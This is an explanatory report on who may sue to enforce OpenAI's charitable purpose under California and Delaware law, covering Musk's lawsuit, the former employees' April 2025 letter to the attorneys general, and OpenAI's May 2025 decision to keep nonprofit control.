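- the attorney general, or anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status".

A reversionary interest is a right to get property back, for instance if the charity stops using it as agreed. A relator is a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Everyone else on the list can sue without permission, but the attorney general must receive notice and may join the case.

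Before 1978 the statute mentioned only the attorney general, but the California Supreme Court had already let trustees sue in *Holt*. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914. In 1961 a majority of its 26 trustees took steps to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and three of the others sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the change, decided that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest" and declined to act. He had not authorised the three trustees to sue either.

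The court let them sue anyway. Traynor reasoned that trustees are few, have a duty to run the charity properly and are in the best position to notice when something is wrong. An attorney general may not find out, or may be too busy with other work. The attorney general had also applied the wrong test, because if donors had given money to train osteopaths, the college had to use it for that, however much good another medical school might do. The court decided only that the three could try to prove that the trustees had broken the trust.

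The former employees and their allies quoted *Holt* in the April letter to argue that the health, education and science projects OpenAI planned for its nonprofit might benefit the public without being the purpose stated in its articles.

Justice McComb, who dissented in *Holt*, thought that only the attorney general could sue and that any change should come from the legislature. The legislature made that change in 1978 by adding directors and the others to the list.

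A director who sues her colleagues may lose her seat before the case is decided. Debra Turner sued four fellow directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in 2017 over a settlement with its founder's son. Six months later they re-elected one another but not her. The lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that she could continue. Guerrero pointed out that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by removing the person who had brought it.

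That ruling came three months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. If California's rules applied to them, Toner and McCauley could have sued only while they were on the board, though they could have continued the case after leaving.

Even someone with a right to sue may find it hard to undo a deal. Under section 5142, a court can't cancel or block a contract unless everyone who signed it is a party to the case, which could mean many investors. It also can't do so if one of the signers paid in good faith without knowing about the charitable restriction, though OpenAI's investors would have trouble claiming they didn't know, since they signed papers accepting that the Charter came first.

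### Delaware's stricter rule

Delaware's main case on charity directors, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), began as a family dispute. Fred Kirby controlled his family's charitable foundation and replaced his siblings on its board with his wife and children. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose owe it the "special duty" that Encode later described to the court in Musk's case. They exceed their legal powers if they do anything that is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals.

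Because they were ousted directors, the siblings could ask a court to review Fred's conduct, but only for harm to the foundation and its beneficiaries or for personal gains by Fred and his family. They lost. Fred had treated them badly, but the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him. The judges also wrote that courts can't second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if those decisions are valid on their face.

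Both sides in a case about OpenAI's December 2024 plan could have relied on this. The April letter argued that ending nonprofit control was a palpable threat to the charitable purpose. OpenAI could have answered that the plan was a judgement about how best to pursue that purpose, and that courts should leave such judgements to the directors.

The judges in *Oberly* compared a charity's beneficiaries, whom the attorney general represents, to a company's stockholders. An attorney general who did not challenge a deal in which directors had a personal interest would "effectively ratify it" for the beneficiaries. If courts applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's restructuring, anyone who challenged it after Jennings agreed not to object would start at a serious disadvantage.

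Donors have little chance of enforcing a charity's purpose in Delaware's courts. Howard Hughes, the aviation tycoon, founded a medical research institute in 1953, ran it as its sole trustee and died in 1976 without naming a successor. The administrator of his estate joined Delaware's attorney general in a lawsuit over who should run it. The judge, Marvel, removed the administrator from the case and let the attorney general continue alone, writing that the attorney general had "exclusive power" to enforce charitable trusts.

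Private people can sometimes sue too, so "exclusive" is slightly too strong. A 1932 Delaware opinion, published by Counsel Stack, accepted that a private person could sue if she had a personal interest "as a beneficiary rather than as a taxpayer". Lawyers call this a special interest, and courts in many states recognise some version of it.

The people who qualify usually belong to a small group that the charity was set up to help. Farrell Fritz's *Court Decides Issue Of Standing To Participate In Cy Pres Proceeding* describes a 1985 New York case about a foundation set up for the employees of particular companies. The state's highest court recognised an exception for such groups, which are entitled to a preference when the charity hands out its money.

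A close connection to a charity does not by itself give someone the right to sue. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* includes a case in which alumni donors and students of Yale claimed a special interest, and the court dismissed their suit. In California, a regional group of Narcotics Anonymous could not sue the organisation that holds the rights to the movement's publications. According to Severson & Werson, the group had not created the trust, and the special-interest rule covered only trusts that their creators can't revoke.

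Delaware's rule for directors is less clear than California's. In *Schoon v. Smith*, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on its behalf, because its stockholders could already do so. That reason doesn't apply to a charity, which has no stockholders, so a charity's director should have a better argument for being allowed to sue. But the board might remove her before she can. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014) describes a Delaware charity whose board removed a bishop as a director. He claimed that the other directors had breached their duties by removing him, and lost.

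### Which state's law applies to OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California. American courts usually decide which state's law applies through the internal affairs doctrine, which Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* explains. The law of the state of incorporation governs relations inside a corporation, including what its managers owe it. Other states' laws still cover what the corporation does to outsiders.

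Even a Californian court would therefore apply mostly Delaware law, including *Oberly*, to a dispute about whether OpenAI's directors had met their duties. California's attorney general can still act under his own state's charity law. It is less certain that an OpenAI director could use California's list of people who may sue. Musk's lawsuit did not test that, because he was suing over his own donations, and Gonzalez Rogers applied California law to them.

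This helped Musk a great deal, because under the rule in Hughes's case, a Delaware court would probably have held that only the attorney general could sue.

### How the court treated Musk

Gonzalez Rogers first addressed Musk's standing in March 2025, in a footnote to her order refusing an injunction. The forum post *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct* quotes the footnote. She wrote that Musk had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for several years, so his right to sue had to come from an interest in its assets. For the purposes of that motion, she accepted that he had such an interest as a settlor, someone who puts property into a trust.

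Some coverage made this sound less certain. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, wrote that the judge had found Musk's standing uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported that he would have no standing if his donations had not created a trust. Fortune's account fits the footnote, because Musk could be a settlor only if there was a trust, and the judge had called whether there was one a toss-up.

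She wrote that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards Musk. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, was more doubtful. She told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract has no more control over a nonprofit's decision to convert than a parent has over a grown child's career.

OpenAI (2025) raised standing again that October, when it asked the judge to end the case before trial. She refused on 15 January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). Her order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026) relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but did not hire anyone qualified, and a Californian court let the donor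 sue. She also cited a 2012 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, which lists settlors among those who can enforce a charitable trust.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no legal interest left in the about $38 million he gave, because he gave it through a charity that passed on donations for OpenAI and through donor-advised funds. A donor to one of these funds gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had used his right to advise and the funds had followed his advice. She thought that ruling otherwise would leave many charitable gifts without anyone to enforce them.

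Musk and OpenAI also disagreed about whether his donations had created a trust. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes does not create one, but a gift for medical research can, even though research is one of those purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk's money was a gift for general purposes. Musk said he had given it on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. The judge left the question for trial, where the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

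Her rulings are the most favourable that any of OpenAI's opponents have won on standing. But they are one federal trial judge's view of California law, which other judges don't have to follow. They also depend on his having given money, and don't extend to people who gave OpenAI only their work.

### What the attorneys general told Musk

Musk also applied, with Zilis, for relator status, which is the state's permission to sue. California turned them down on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that their request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reported.

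The letter seems to have brought up Musk's attempt two months earlier to buy OpenAI. *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* (Eslinger, 2025) reports his lawyers' complaint that the letter "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the investors behind the bid. Noble had good reason to be wary, because someone trying to buy a charity's assets is an odd choice to represent the public in a case about those assets.

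Musk asked the office to reconsider, and his lawyers said they might take the matter to a state court. In June, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

None of this meant that Bonta approved of OpenAI's plan. The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) noted that his office was still involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits. Jennings did not join Musk either, but the court accepted an amicus brief she filed on his request for an injunction, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Both officials continued their own reviews.

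### Five people and one bad deal

Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit sells, at a fair price, its power to choose the PBC's directors to investors, and promises to spend the money on hospitals. Five people think the sale violates the nonprofit's charitable purpose and want a court to stop it.

| Who wants to sue | Under California's rules | Under Delaware's rules |
|---|---|---|
| An attorney general | Yes | Yes |
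| A sitting director of the nonprofit | Yes, even if the board later removes her | Probably |
| A donor | Probably, if the gift came with terms | Probably not |
| A former employee with vested equity | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| A member of the public | No | No |

The attorney general and the director can both argue, as in *Holt*, that hospitals are a good cause but not the charity's purpose. The donor must first show that she gave money for a specific purpose. The member of the public is one of OpenAI's intended beneficiaries, but so is everyone else, and a court would worry about having to hear suits from all of them.

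The former employee is not an officer or director of the nonprofit. She probably did not work for it if she joined after 2019, when all the staff moved to the for-profit company. So she would need an interest in the charity's assets to sue in California.

A current or former employee's equity in OpenAI's business probably isn't an interest in the nonprofit's assets, though it looks like one. Those assets are the nonprofit's own stake in the business and its power over it. Her stake is separate and gives her no claim on them. The papers in which she accepted that the Charter came first are a contract, but they gave her no share of those assets either. The restructuring might even make her richer, since investors tend to pay more for a company they control.

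As a shareholder, she might have a claim against the PBC's directors, but it would not enforce the nonprofit's duties. The April letter also warned that shareholder lawsuits would mostly push a PBC towards profit.

She could argue instead that she has a special interest. Her best point is that she knows things the attorney general doesn't, which was one of Traynor's reasons for letting trustees sue. But Traynor also relied on the fact that trustees are few and have a duty to manage the charity. There are at least hundreds of former employees, and they have no such duty. Unlike the workers in the New York case, they are not the people the charity was set up to help.

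Finally, she might argue that accepting lower pay for the sake of the mission made her a donor too. A charitable trust needs property, and a court would probably not treat unpaid effort as property, especially if she worked for the for-profit company. A former employee who had also given the nonprofit money on stated terms would have a much better case.

### What she can still do

She can complain to an attorney general, which requires no standing. The April letter did this, and so did the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which asked Bonta to sue OpenAI and move its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. An attorney general can ignore a complaint, but a good complaint can supply the inside knowledge that Traynor thought these offices lacked.

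If someone else is already suing, she can testify, as Campbell did, or file an amicus brief, which the court may refuse, but she doesn't decide what the case is about.

She could also apply to become a relator, though none of the former employees appears to have done so. A group of them would have had a better chance than Musk, because they were not trying to buy the company. Bonta's office would probably still have asked about their OpenAI equity and anyone in the group who worked for Anthropic. The bigger problem is that an attorney general who thinks a case is worth bringing can bring it himself. Relator status would be most useful when he agrees with the former employees but has no staff to spare.

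### Should more people be able to sue?

The April letter asked that attorneys general, directors and "parties with a special interest" be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to put its mission first. For directors, this would mostly clarify the law, since California already gives them this power and Delaware law leaves it uncertain. Adding parties with a special interest could change much more, but the letter did not define the term. Under its usual legal meaning, most of the former employees who signed would still have been unable to sue.

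A state legislature could settle this by specifying who can sue. California did so for directors in 1978, and the judges in *Schoon* noted that Delaware's legislature could do the same.

The main objection is that charities would face harassing lawsuits, and Musk's case is good evidence for it. OpenAI spent almost two years defending itself in federal court against the owner of a competitor, and failed to get the whole case dismissed before trial. But the same lawsuit uncovered Brockman's private notes and the 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control, which the public might never have seen if only attorneys general could sue.

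The objection is weaker against a small, defined group. Traynor answered it in *Holt* by pointing out that trustees are few. A legislature could limit lawsuits by former employees by requiring several of them to act together. California already has a similar rule that lets a charity's members ask a court to remove a director if enough of them join the request, and it never requires more than 20. A requirement of 20 would have been too high for the former employees in April 2025, when twelve signed the brief and ten signed the letter.

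## What did former employees ask the attorneys general to do?

On 17 April 2025, ten former employees and 25 other people wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control, however much money the nonprofit might get for giving up control.

### Who signed

The organisers delivered the letter to OpenAI's board on 22 April, NBC DFW reported, and published it the next day under the title Not for Private Gain. Its 37 signatories are 35 people and two organisations, the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project. Ten of the signatories are former OpenAI employees, as the Associated Press correctly reported in Newsday. Press counts differ because Goldman named nine and left out Page Hedley, whose name comes first on the letter.

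According to the newsletter Obsolete, the three main authors were Hedley, a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018; Gandhi of Encode; and Whitmer, the lawyer who had worked on Encode's court brief. Former employees were a minority of both the main authors and the signatories. The other signatories included seven legal scholars and three Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

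The letter contains little inside information. It relies on charity law and on public statements by OpenAI's leaders, and the former employees described their own experience in separate statements to the press. Hilton said that throughout his five years at OpenAI, leaders had described the duty to humanity as "a legally binding promise". Hedley worried that under the new structure nobody would be able to tell OpenAI's managers not to rush a product out.

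Writing to the attorneys general let people oppose the restructuring without helping Musk. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit and others were "understandably cynical" about it. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

### Why no price would be enough

The signatories began by distinguishing OpenAI's charitable purpose from building AGI. They quoted Brockman's 2019 statement that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

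They then argued that the nonprofit needs control of the business to pursue that purpose. Whoever runs a company about to build AGI decides when to release it, who can use it and whether to wait for more safety tests. The nonprofit's directors had to make those decisions for humanity's benefit, but a PBC's directors would have no such duty.

OpenAI had once seemed to agree that a PBC was not enough. When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why the company had not become one, he replied on the forum Hacker News that it "needed to custom-write rules", such as a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control. Under the December 2024 plan, the company would have become a PBC and dropped at least two of those three rules.

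The signatories argued that if the nonprofit achieves its purpose through control, selling control defeats that purpose at any price. They compared OpenAI to an imaginary charity that exists to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial. In 1943 this charity controls the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. If it sold control to a company and spent the money on other good causes, it would be rich but have no say over the bomb.

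They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court thought even a premium paid for control would not make up for losing it. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Delaware, but the argument is if anything stronger for OpenAI. The Hershey trust could support its school with money from any source, while OpenAI's purpose concerns the technology the company is building.

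The claim that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of OpenAI is still too strong. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI is only one AI company, and that others could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. A fully independent nonprofit that spent $150 billion lobbying for binding rules on every company might do more for humanity than one that controls a single laboratory. The signatories thought money could no longer buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. Nobody has tried spending $150 billion this way, so it is hard to know who is right.

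But OpenAI wasn't proposing anything like this. It planned to spend the money on health care, education and science, which the nonprofit could already support. The nonprofit had given away more than $10 million in its 2020 financial year and $2.6 million in 2023. It might not even have been paid for giving up control, because OpenAI had offered only to exchange the nonprofit's financial interest in the business for shares. The signatories noticed that the announcement didn't put a value on the power to run the company.

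### The six safeguards

The signatories set out what the restructuring would do to six safeguards:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits are capped, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
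| OpenAI is committed to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No, by default |
| OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, and assist it | Yes | Unknown |

The last column describes what would happen if OpenAI made no further promises. The company could have written stronger duties into the PBC's founding documents, but it had not offered to. The signatories added that the PBC could easily drop a voluntary promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

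The middle column makes the existing structure look better than it had been in practice. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests, breaking its promise of computing power for safety research and forcing restrictive exit agreements on staff, all while under nonprofit control. They addressed this problem in a footnote, arguing that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, "the answer is to enforce it". That is a good reason to keep the commitment, but enforcement depends on directors or attorneys general who are willing to act.

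### The two requests

The signatories first asked Bonta and Jennings to make OpenAI answer 13 questions. Several were about the board, including whether it had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring and whether any director would receive shares in the new company. Another asked what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024. They also asked who could intervene if the PBC took actions that were clearly harmful to humanity.

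Their second request was to stop the restructuring as planned and preserve all six safeguards. They recognised that this would not be enough, since the safeguards had not prevented management from trying to remove them. So they asked the attorneys general to change the board as well:

- **Removal:** any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on restructuring should go.
- **Independence:** most directors should have no personal interest in the for-profit company, direct or indirect.
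- **Expertise:** the board should know enough to recognise when the company is acting against the mission.
- **Resources:** it should have the staff and budget to oversee a company with thousands of employees and a valuation of $300 billion.
- **Information:** OpenAI should regularly tell the board about any activities that might conflict with the mission, and directors should get prompt, detailed answers from management.
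- **Oversight:** the attorneys general, or an independent body they appoint, should supervise these changes.

Toner and McCauley had been unable to rely on what Altman told them, and the demand for information addressed that problem. Future directors would be in much the same position if the nonprofit kept control without getting better information.

### Would the charity control a company that no longer mattered?

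The best objection to the letter is that OpenAI may have been right that it needed more capital to keep up. If so, preserving the nonprofit's rights over OpenAI could make them worthless, because another company might build AGI instead.

The Japanese investor SoftBank had just led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI. NBC DFW reported that investors could cut the amount by up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. According to Obsolete, the company had raised more than $46 billion since October and had reportedly given investors the right to ask for most of it back if it missed certain deadlines.

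The signatories replied that OpenAI's structure was supposed to put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI exists to benefit humanity, so a stronger position in the race helps that mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins. They doubted this, given its record on safety and honesty. In their view, the main thing that set OpenAI apart was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the company was proposing to give up to beat its rivals.

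An example with invented figures shows what each side needed to believe. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of building AGI first if the nonprofit keeps control, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Giving up control is worthwhile only if OpenAI would keep at least two-thirds of whatever makes it better for humanity than its rivals. If it would become no better than they are, the extra 10 percentage points are worth nothing to the nonprofit.

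OpenAI had also begun to argue that an American company had to reach AGI before a Chinese one. The signatories replied that America had other leading AI companies. They said that if beating China mattered that much, a nonprofit could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American laboratory or to the government. They thought a company run for profit might even damage American interests, for instance by selling its technology abroad.

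This part of their reply depends on there being a competitor that deserves the help. The signatories accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but they did not name one. They wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it thought any competitor shared its mission. The question was awkward for OpenAI because answering yes would mean that losing to that competitor would be less of a disaster, and answering no would require an explanation.

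Their most convincing answer was that OpenAI had not shown why the nonprofit had to give up control for the company to raise money. OpenAI effectively conceded this when it revised its plan in May.

But the signatories also wanted to keep the caps, which investors objected to. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor who signed the letter, argued in a separate statement that a cap of 100 times the original investment "does not really constrain" fundraising. For someone investing at a valuation of $300 billion, a cap that high would start to matter only when OpenAI was worth about $30 trillion. However, OpenAI had planned lower caps for later investors, so it might well have had trouble raising some of the money if the attorneys general had granted everything in the letter.

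### The coalition that wanted the assets moved

A different coalition, made up of Californian foundations and nonprofits, had already asked Bonta on 29 January 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, as the San Francisco Foundation announced in *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). The coalition followed up on 9 April with the 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

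More than 50 organisations signed the petition, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They included unions of food, care and transport workers and large charities such as the California Endowment. They wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, work out the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits. They modelled this on the health insurance conversions of the 1990s, one of which created the California Wellness Foundation, a signatory.

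The coalition valued the assets at "up to $300 billion", but that was the reported value of the whole company, in which Microsoft and other investors had large claims. By the petition's own estimate, the nonprofit could expect no more than 2% of profits for the foreseeable future.

Both coalitions objected to the end of nonprofit control. The petitioners concluded from the board's defeat in November 2023 that the nonprofit could not protect its assets and that somebody else should have them. The April letter's signatories concluded instead that the board should be strengthened and stay in charge.

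If OpenAI had paid a full price to an independent foundation and ended nonprofit control, the petitioners would have got most of what they wanted and the former employees would have lost. The two groups still disagreed after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Fred Blackwell, who ran the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted the assets in a public trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests", according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. The former employees wanted the nonprofit to control OpenAI, which a trust that separate could hardly do.

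According to OpenAI, the petitioners attributed support for Altman in the 2023 staff revolt to employees' "financial stakes", which the company's lawyers called an "outrageous claim". The lawyers defended the 2019 structure against OpenAI's other critics by quoting the twelve former employees, who had told the court that it was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". The former employees had praised the structure to stop OpenAI from abandoning it.

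### The "OpenAI Files" and the August letter

Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025) online on 18 June. The report collects criticisms of the restructuring, safety practices, Altman's honesty and directors' conflicts of interest. The groups called on OpenAI to keep the profit caps and put its mission first. They said they had taken no money or help from Musk or OpenAI's competitors.

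The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) advertised testimony from "dozens of ex-employees", but it is a collection of publicly documented concerns rather than another joint action by former employees. It quotes Murati and Sutskever from The Atlantic, both expressing doubts about Altman leading OpenAI to AGI, and Leike from his posts on X. None of the three signed the April letter, and being quoted does not mean they supported the report's recommendations. The report made existing criticisms easier to find but gave the attorneys general little new evidence.

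Former staff signed an open letter to OpenAI on 4 August. Encode AI (2025) counted more than 100 signatories, nine of them "former OpenAI team members". Hilton was one, according to Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. Toner, a former director but not a former employee, also signed. The signatories complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" and making a deal on humanity's behalf.

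They asked OpenAI seven questions, most of which had already come up in April. They asked whether the mission would still legally come before profit, whether directors would gain financially, and what would happen to the profit caps, the Charter and AGI. They also asked to see the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its business, which OpenAI had not published in full.

The April letter's lead authors organised this appeal with the Midas Project and the coalition behind the petition, which by then was called EyesOnOpenAI and had more than 60 members. They asked only for information, a request both coalitions could support without agreeing on whether the nonprofit should run OpenAI or hand over its assets.

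## Why did OpenAI drop its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025?

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after former employees and their allies published the April letter, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. The main reason was probably the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to block the old plan. The former employees may have influenced those two offices, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The former employees doubted that OpenAI had conceded much.

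### What OpenAI announced

The for-profit company would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would now control it as well as own a large stake in it. In OpenAI's (2025) announcement, Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, wrote that the directors had decided this after listening to "civic leaders" and holding talks with both attorneys general's staff.

Altman gave employees the same explanation in a letter that day. He also said OpenAI would remove its profit caps. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

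Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the same people as its own board. He would not say how big the nonprofit's stake would be, according to *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that he called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure.

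### Who changed the board's mind?

The best-supported explanation is that the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change its plan. Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2024 to ask about reports of a conversion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), and California sent its own questions in December. The Delaware Department of Justice later wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) also attributes the change to their discussions with the company.

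Both sides had reasons to tell this story. Jennings is an elected official and could take credit for a popular result, while OpenAI still needed her and Bonta not to object to the rest of the restructuring. But that need is also a good reason to believe them, because OpenAI could lose billions of dollars of investment if either office held up the deal. Neither side has explained what the "prompting" involved or whether anyone threatened to sue. On the day of the announcement, Bonta's office said only that the matter was ongoing and that it was in "continued conversations" with OpenAI.

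Musk's lawsuit probably added to the pressure. Altman apparently told reporters that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, but he was unlikely to credit Musk even if it had. Oreskovic (2025) seemed to doubt the denial, replying "Sure" in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*. OpenAI was about to go on trial for abandoning its nonprofit origins, and it would look better with the nonprofit still in charge. However, the judge's ruling that several of Musk's claims could continue came only four days before the announcement, and OpenAI had probably been working on the new plan for longer than that. The judge's "toss-up" remark in March is a more likely influence.

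Musk may also have affected the decision by trying to buy OpenAI in February. The Financial Times reported that month that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would make a hostile takeover harder. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Page Hedley, the former employee whose name came first on the April letter, said his "cynical, best guess" was that OpenAI had taken something it was already considering for its own reasons and presented it as a big concession.

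If Hedley was right, the April letter achieved less than it seemed to. That conclusion is unflattering to him as one of the letter's main authors, but he also had a reason to play down what OpenAI had given up, because he wanted the attorneys general to keep pressing the company.

The influence of the coalition of Californian nonprofits is harder to judge. Its petition reached Bonta on 9 April. Its leaders may have been among the "civic leaders" OpenAI said it had listened to, but OpenAI might equally have meant the advisers it appointed on 15 April to guide its charitable work, such as Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. The coalition mainly wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits, which the new plan did not do.

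The new plan was closer to what the former employees had asked for. They had filed their court brief and sent the April letter less than a month before the announcement. But OpenAI didn't mention them in its explanation, and Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring for six months before they wrote to her.

In a podcast interview recorded that November (80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*), Tyler Whitmer, another of the April letter's main authors, acknowledged that Delaware had already been paying attention. He said "I don't think we'll ever really know" how much outside pressure mattered, but he believed it had helped a lot. In his view, the campaigners showed the two offices that they had public support and explained why ordinary questions of company law matter more when the company is trying to build AGI. That is plausible, because the offices had many other cases and probably few people who knew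 much about AI.

Investors do not seem to have asked for the change, but their acceptance made it feasible. Altman said the new structure worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". He still expected SoftBank's money, although SoftBank could reduce its commitment if OpenAI did not restructure. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective, according to Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). Investors would still get ordinary shares without a profit cap. Microsoft, however, was still negotiating over the new arrangement.

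This suggests OpenAI could meet the attorneys general's main demand and still keep most of what it wanted. It also made the former employees suspicious.

### Control as a manager and control as a shareholder

On 12 May, five people from the group behind the April letter wrote to the attorneys general again. Hedley was the only one who had worked at OpenAI. The others were Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff, a law professor who had written a book on PBCs.

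In the letter, published by Not For Private Gain (2025), they welcomed the news as a sign that the nonprofit's board was "open minded and responsive to external concerns". They wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by control. So they considered what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI added no special rules.

Under the 2019 structure, a company wholly owned by the nonprofit was the sole manager of the business, so the nonprofit's board could give orders, such as to delay a product or dismiss an executive. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, the company's own directors run the business. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect those directors, may be able to remove them, and can vote on major changes such as a merger. The five quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that describes shareholders'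 control as "often latent and indirect".

The directors' duties would also change, from putting the mission first to balancing it against other interests. All PBC directors have this duty, so the nonprofit could not change it by controlling the votes that elect them.

Hedley illustrated the difference with an example in which investors want OpenAI to release a model next week, but its safety testers need two more months.

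Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board must put the charitable purpose first, and it can order the company to delay a release. If the board lets the release go ahead to please investors, an attorney general can take it to court.

In an ordinary PBC, the PBC's directors decide whether to release the model. They can weigh the benefits of more testing against the cost of delay to shareholders, and lawfully choose to release it. The nonprofit can't overrule them. It might be able to replace them, but the model might already be out by then, and the new directors would have the same duty to balance these interests and could make the same choice.

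An attorney general could ask whether the nonprofit's board had used its powers properly, but could not sue the PBC's directors just for favouring profit. Shareholders could sue, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. But the five knew of no reported case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit through a shareholder suit.

Taylor's statement that the same people would probably sit on both boards complicates this. Directors who cared about safety could legally vote to delay the model at the PBC. If they voted to release it, the nonprofit's remedy would be for the same people to remove themselves. So the nonprofit's power to choose directors would be much more useful if some of its board did not also sit on the PBC's.

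Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University who appeared on the podcast with Hedley, thought "defaults don't matter much" in a private company, because its founders and investors can write their own rules. He also argued that Altman and the investors would have a lot of informal power under any structure, as the old board had learned in November 2023.

Weiss was right that OpenAI could write better rules, but it had not promised to, and the five were asking the attorneys general to require it to. They wanted the PBC's founding document to say that its directors and officers owed their main duty to the mission and the Charter. To enforce this, they wanted OpenAI either to give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, starting with the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, or to create other oversight as independent and strong as that of the attorneys general.

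Weiss's point about informal power is harder to answer. No legal document could have made it easy for the nonprofit to overrule nearly all of OpenAI's staff. But a clear duty to the mission could still affect ordinary decisions that are unlikely to cause a staff revolt, such as whether to spend another two months on testing.

OpenAI told Reuters that the nonprofit would "continue to have control over the PBC, full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). The five had assumed that the nonprofit would control the votes and were asking what it could do with them, so this statement did not answer their question.

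### What OpenAI told California

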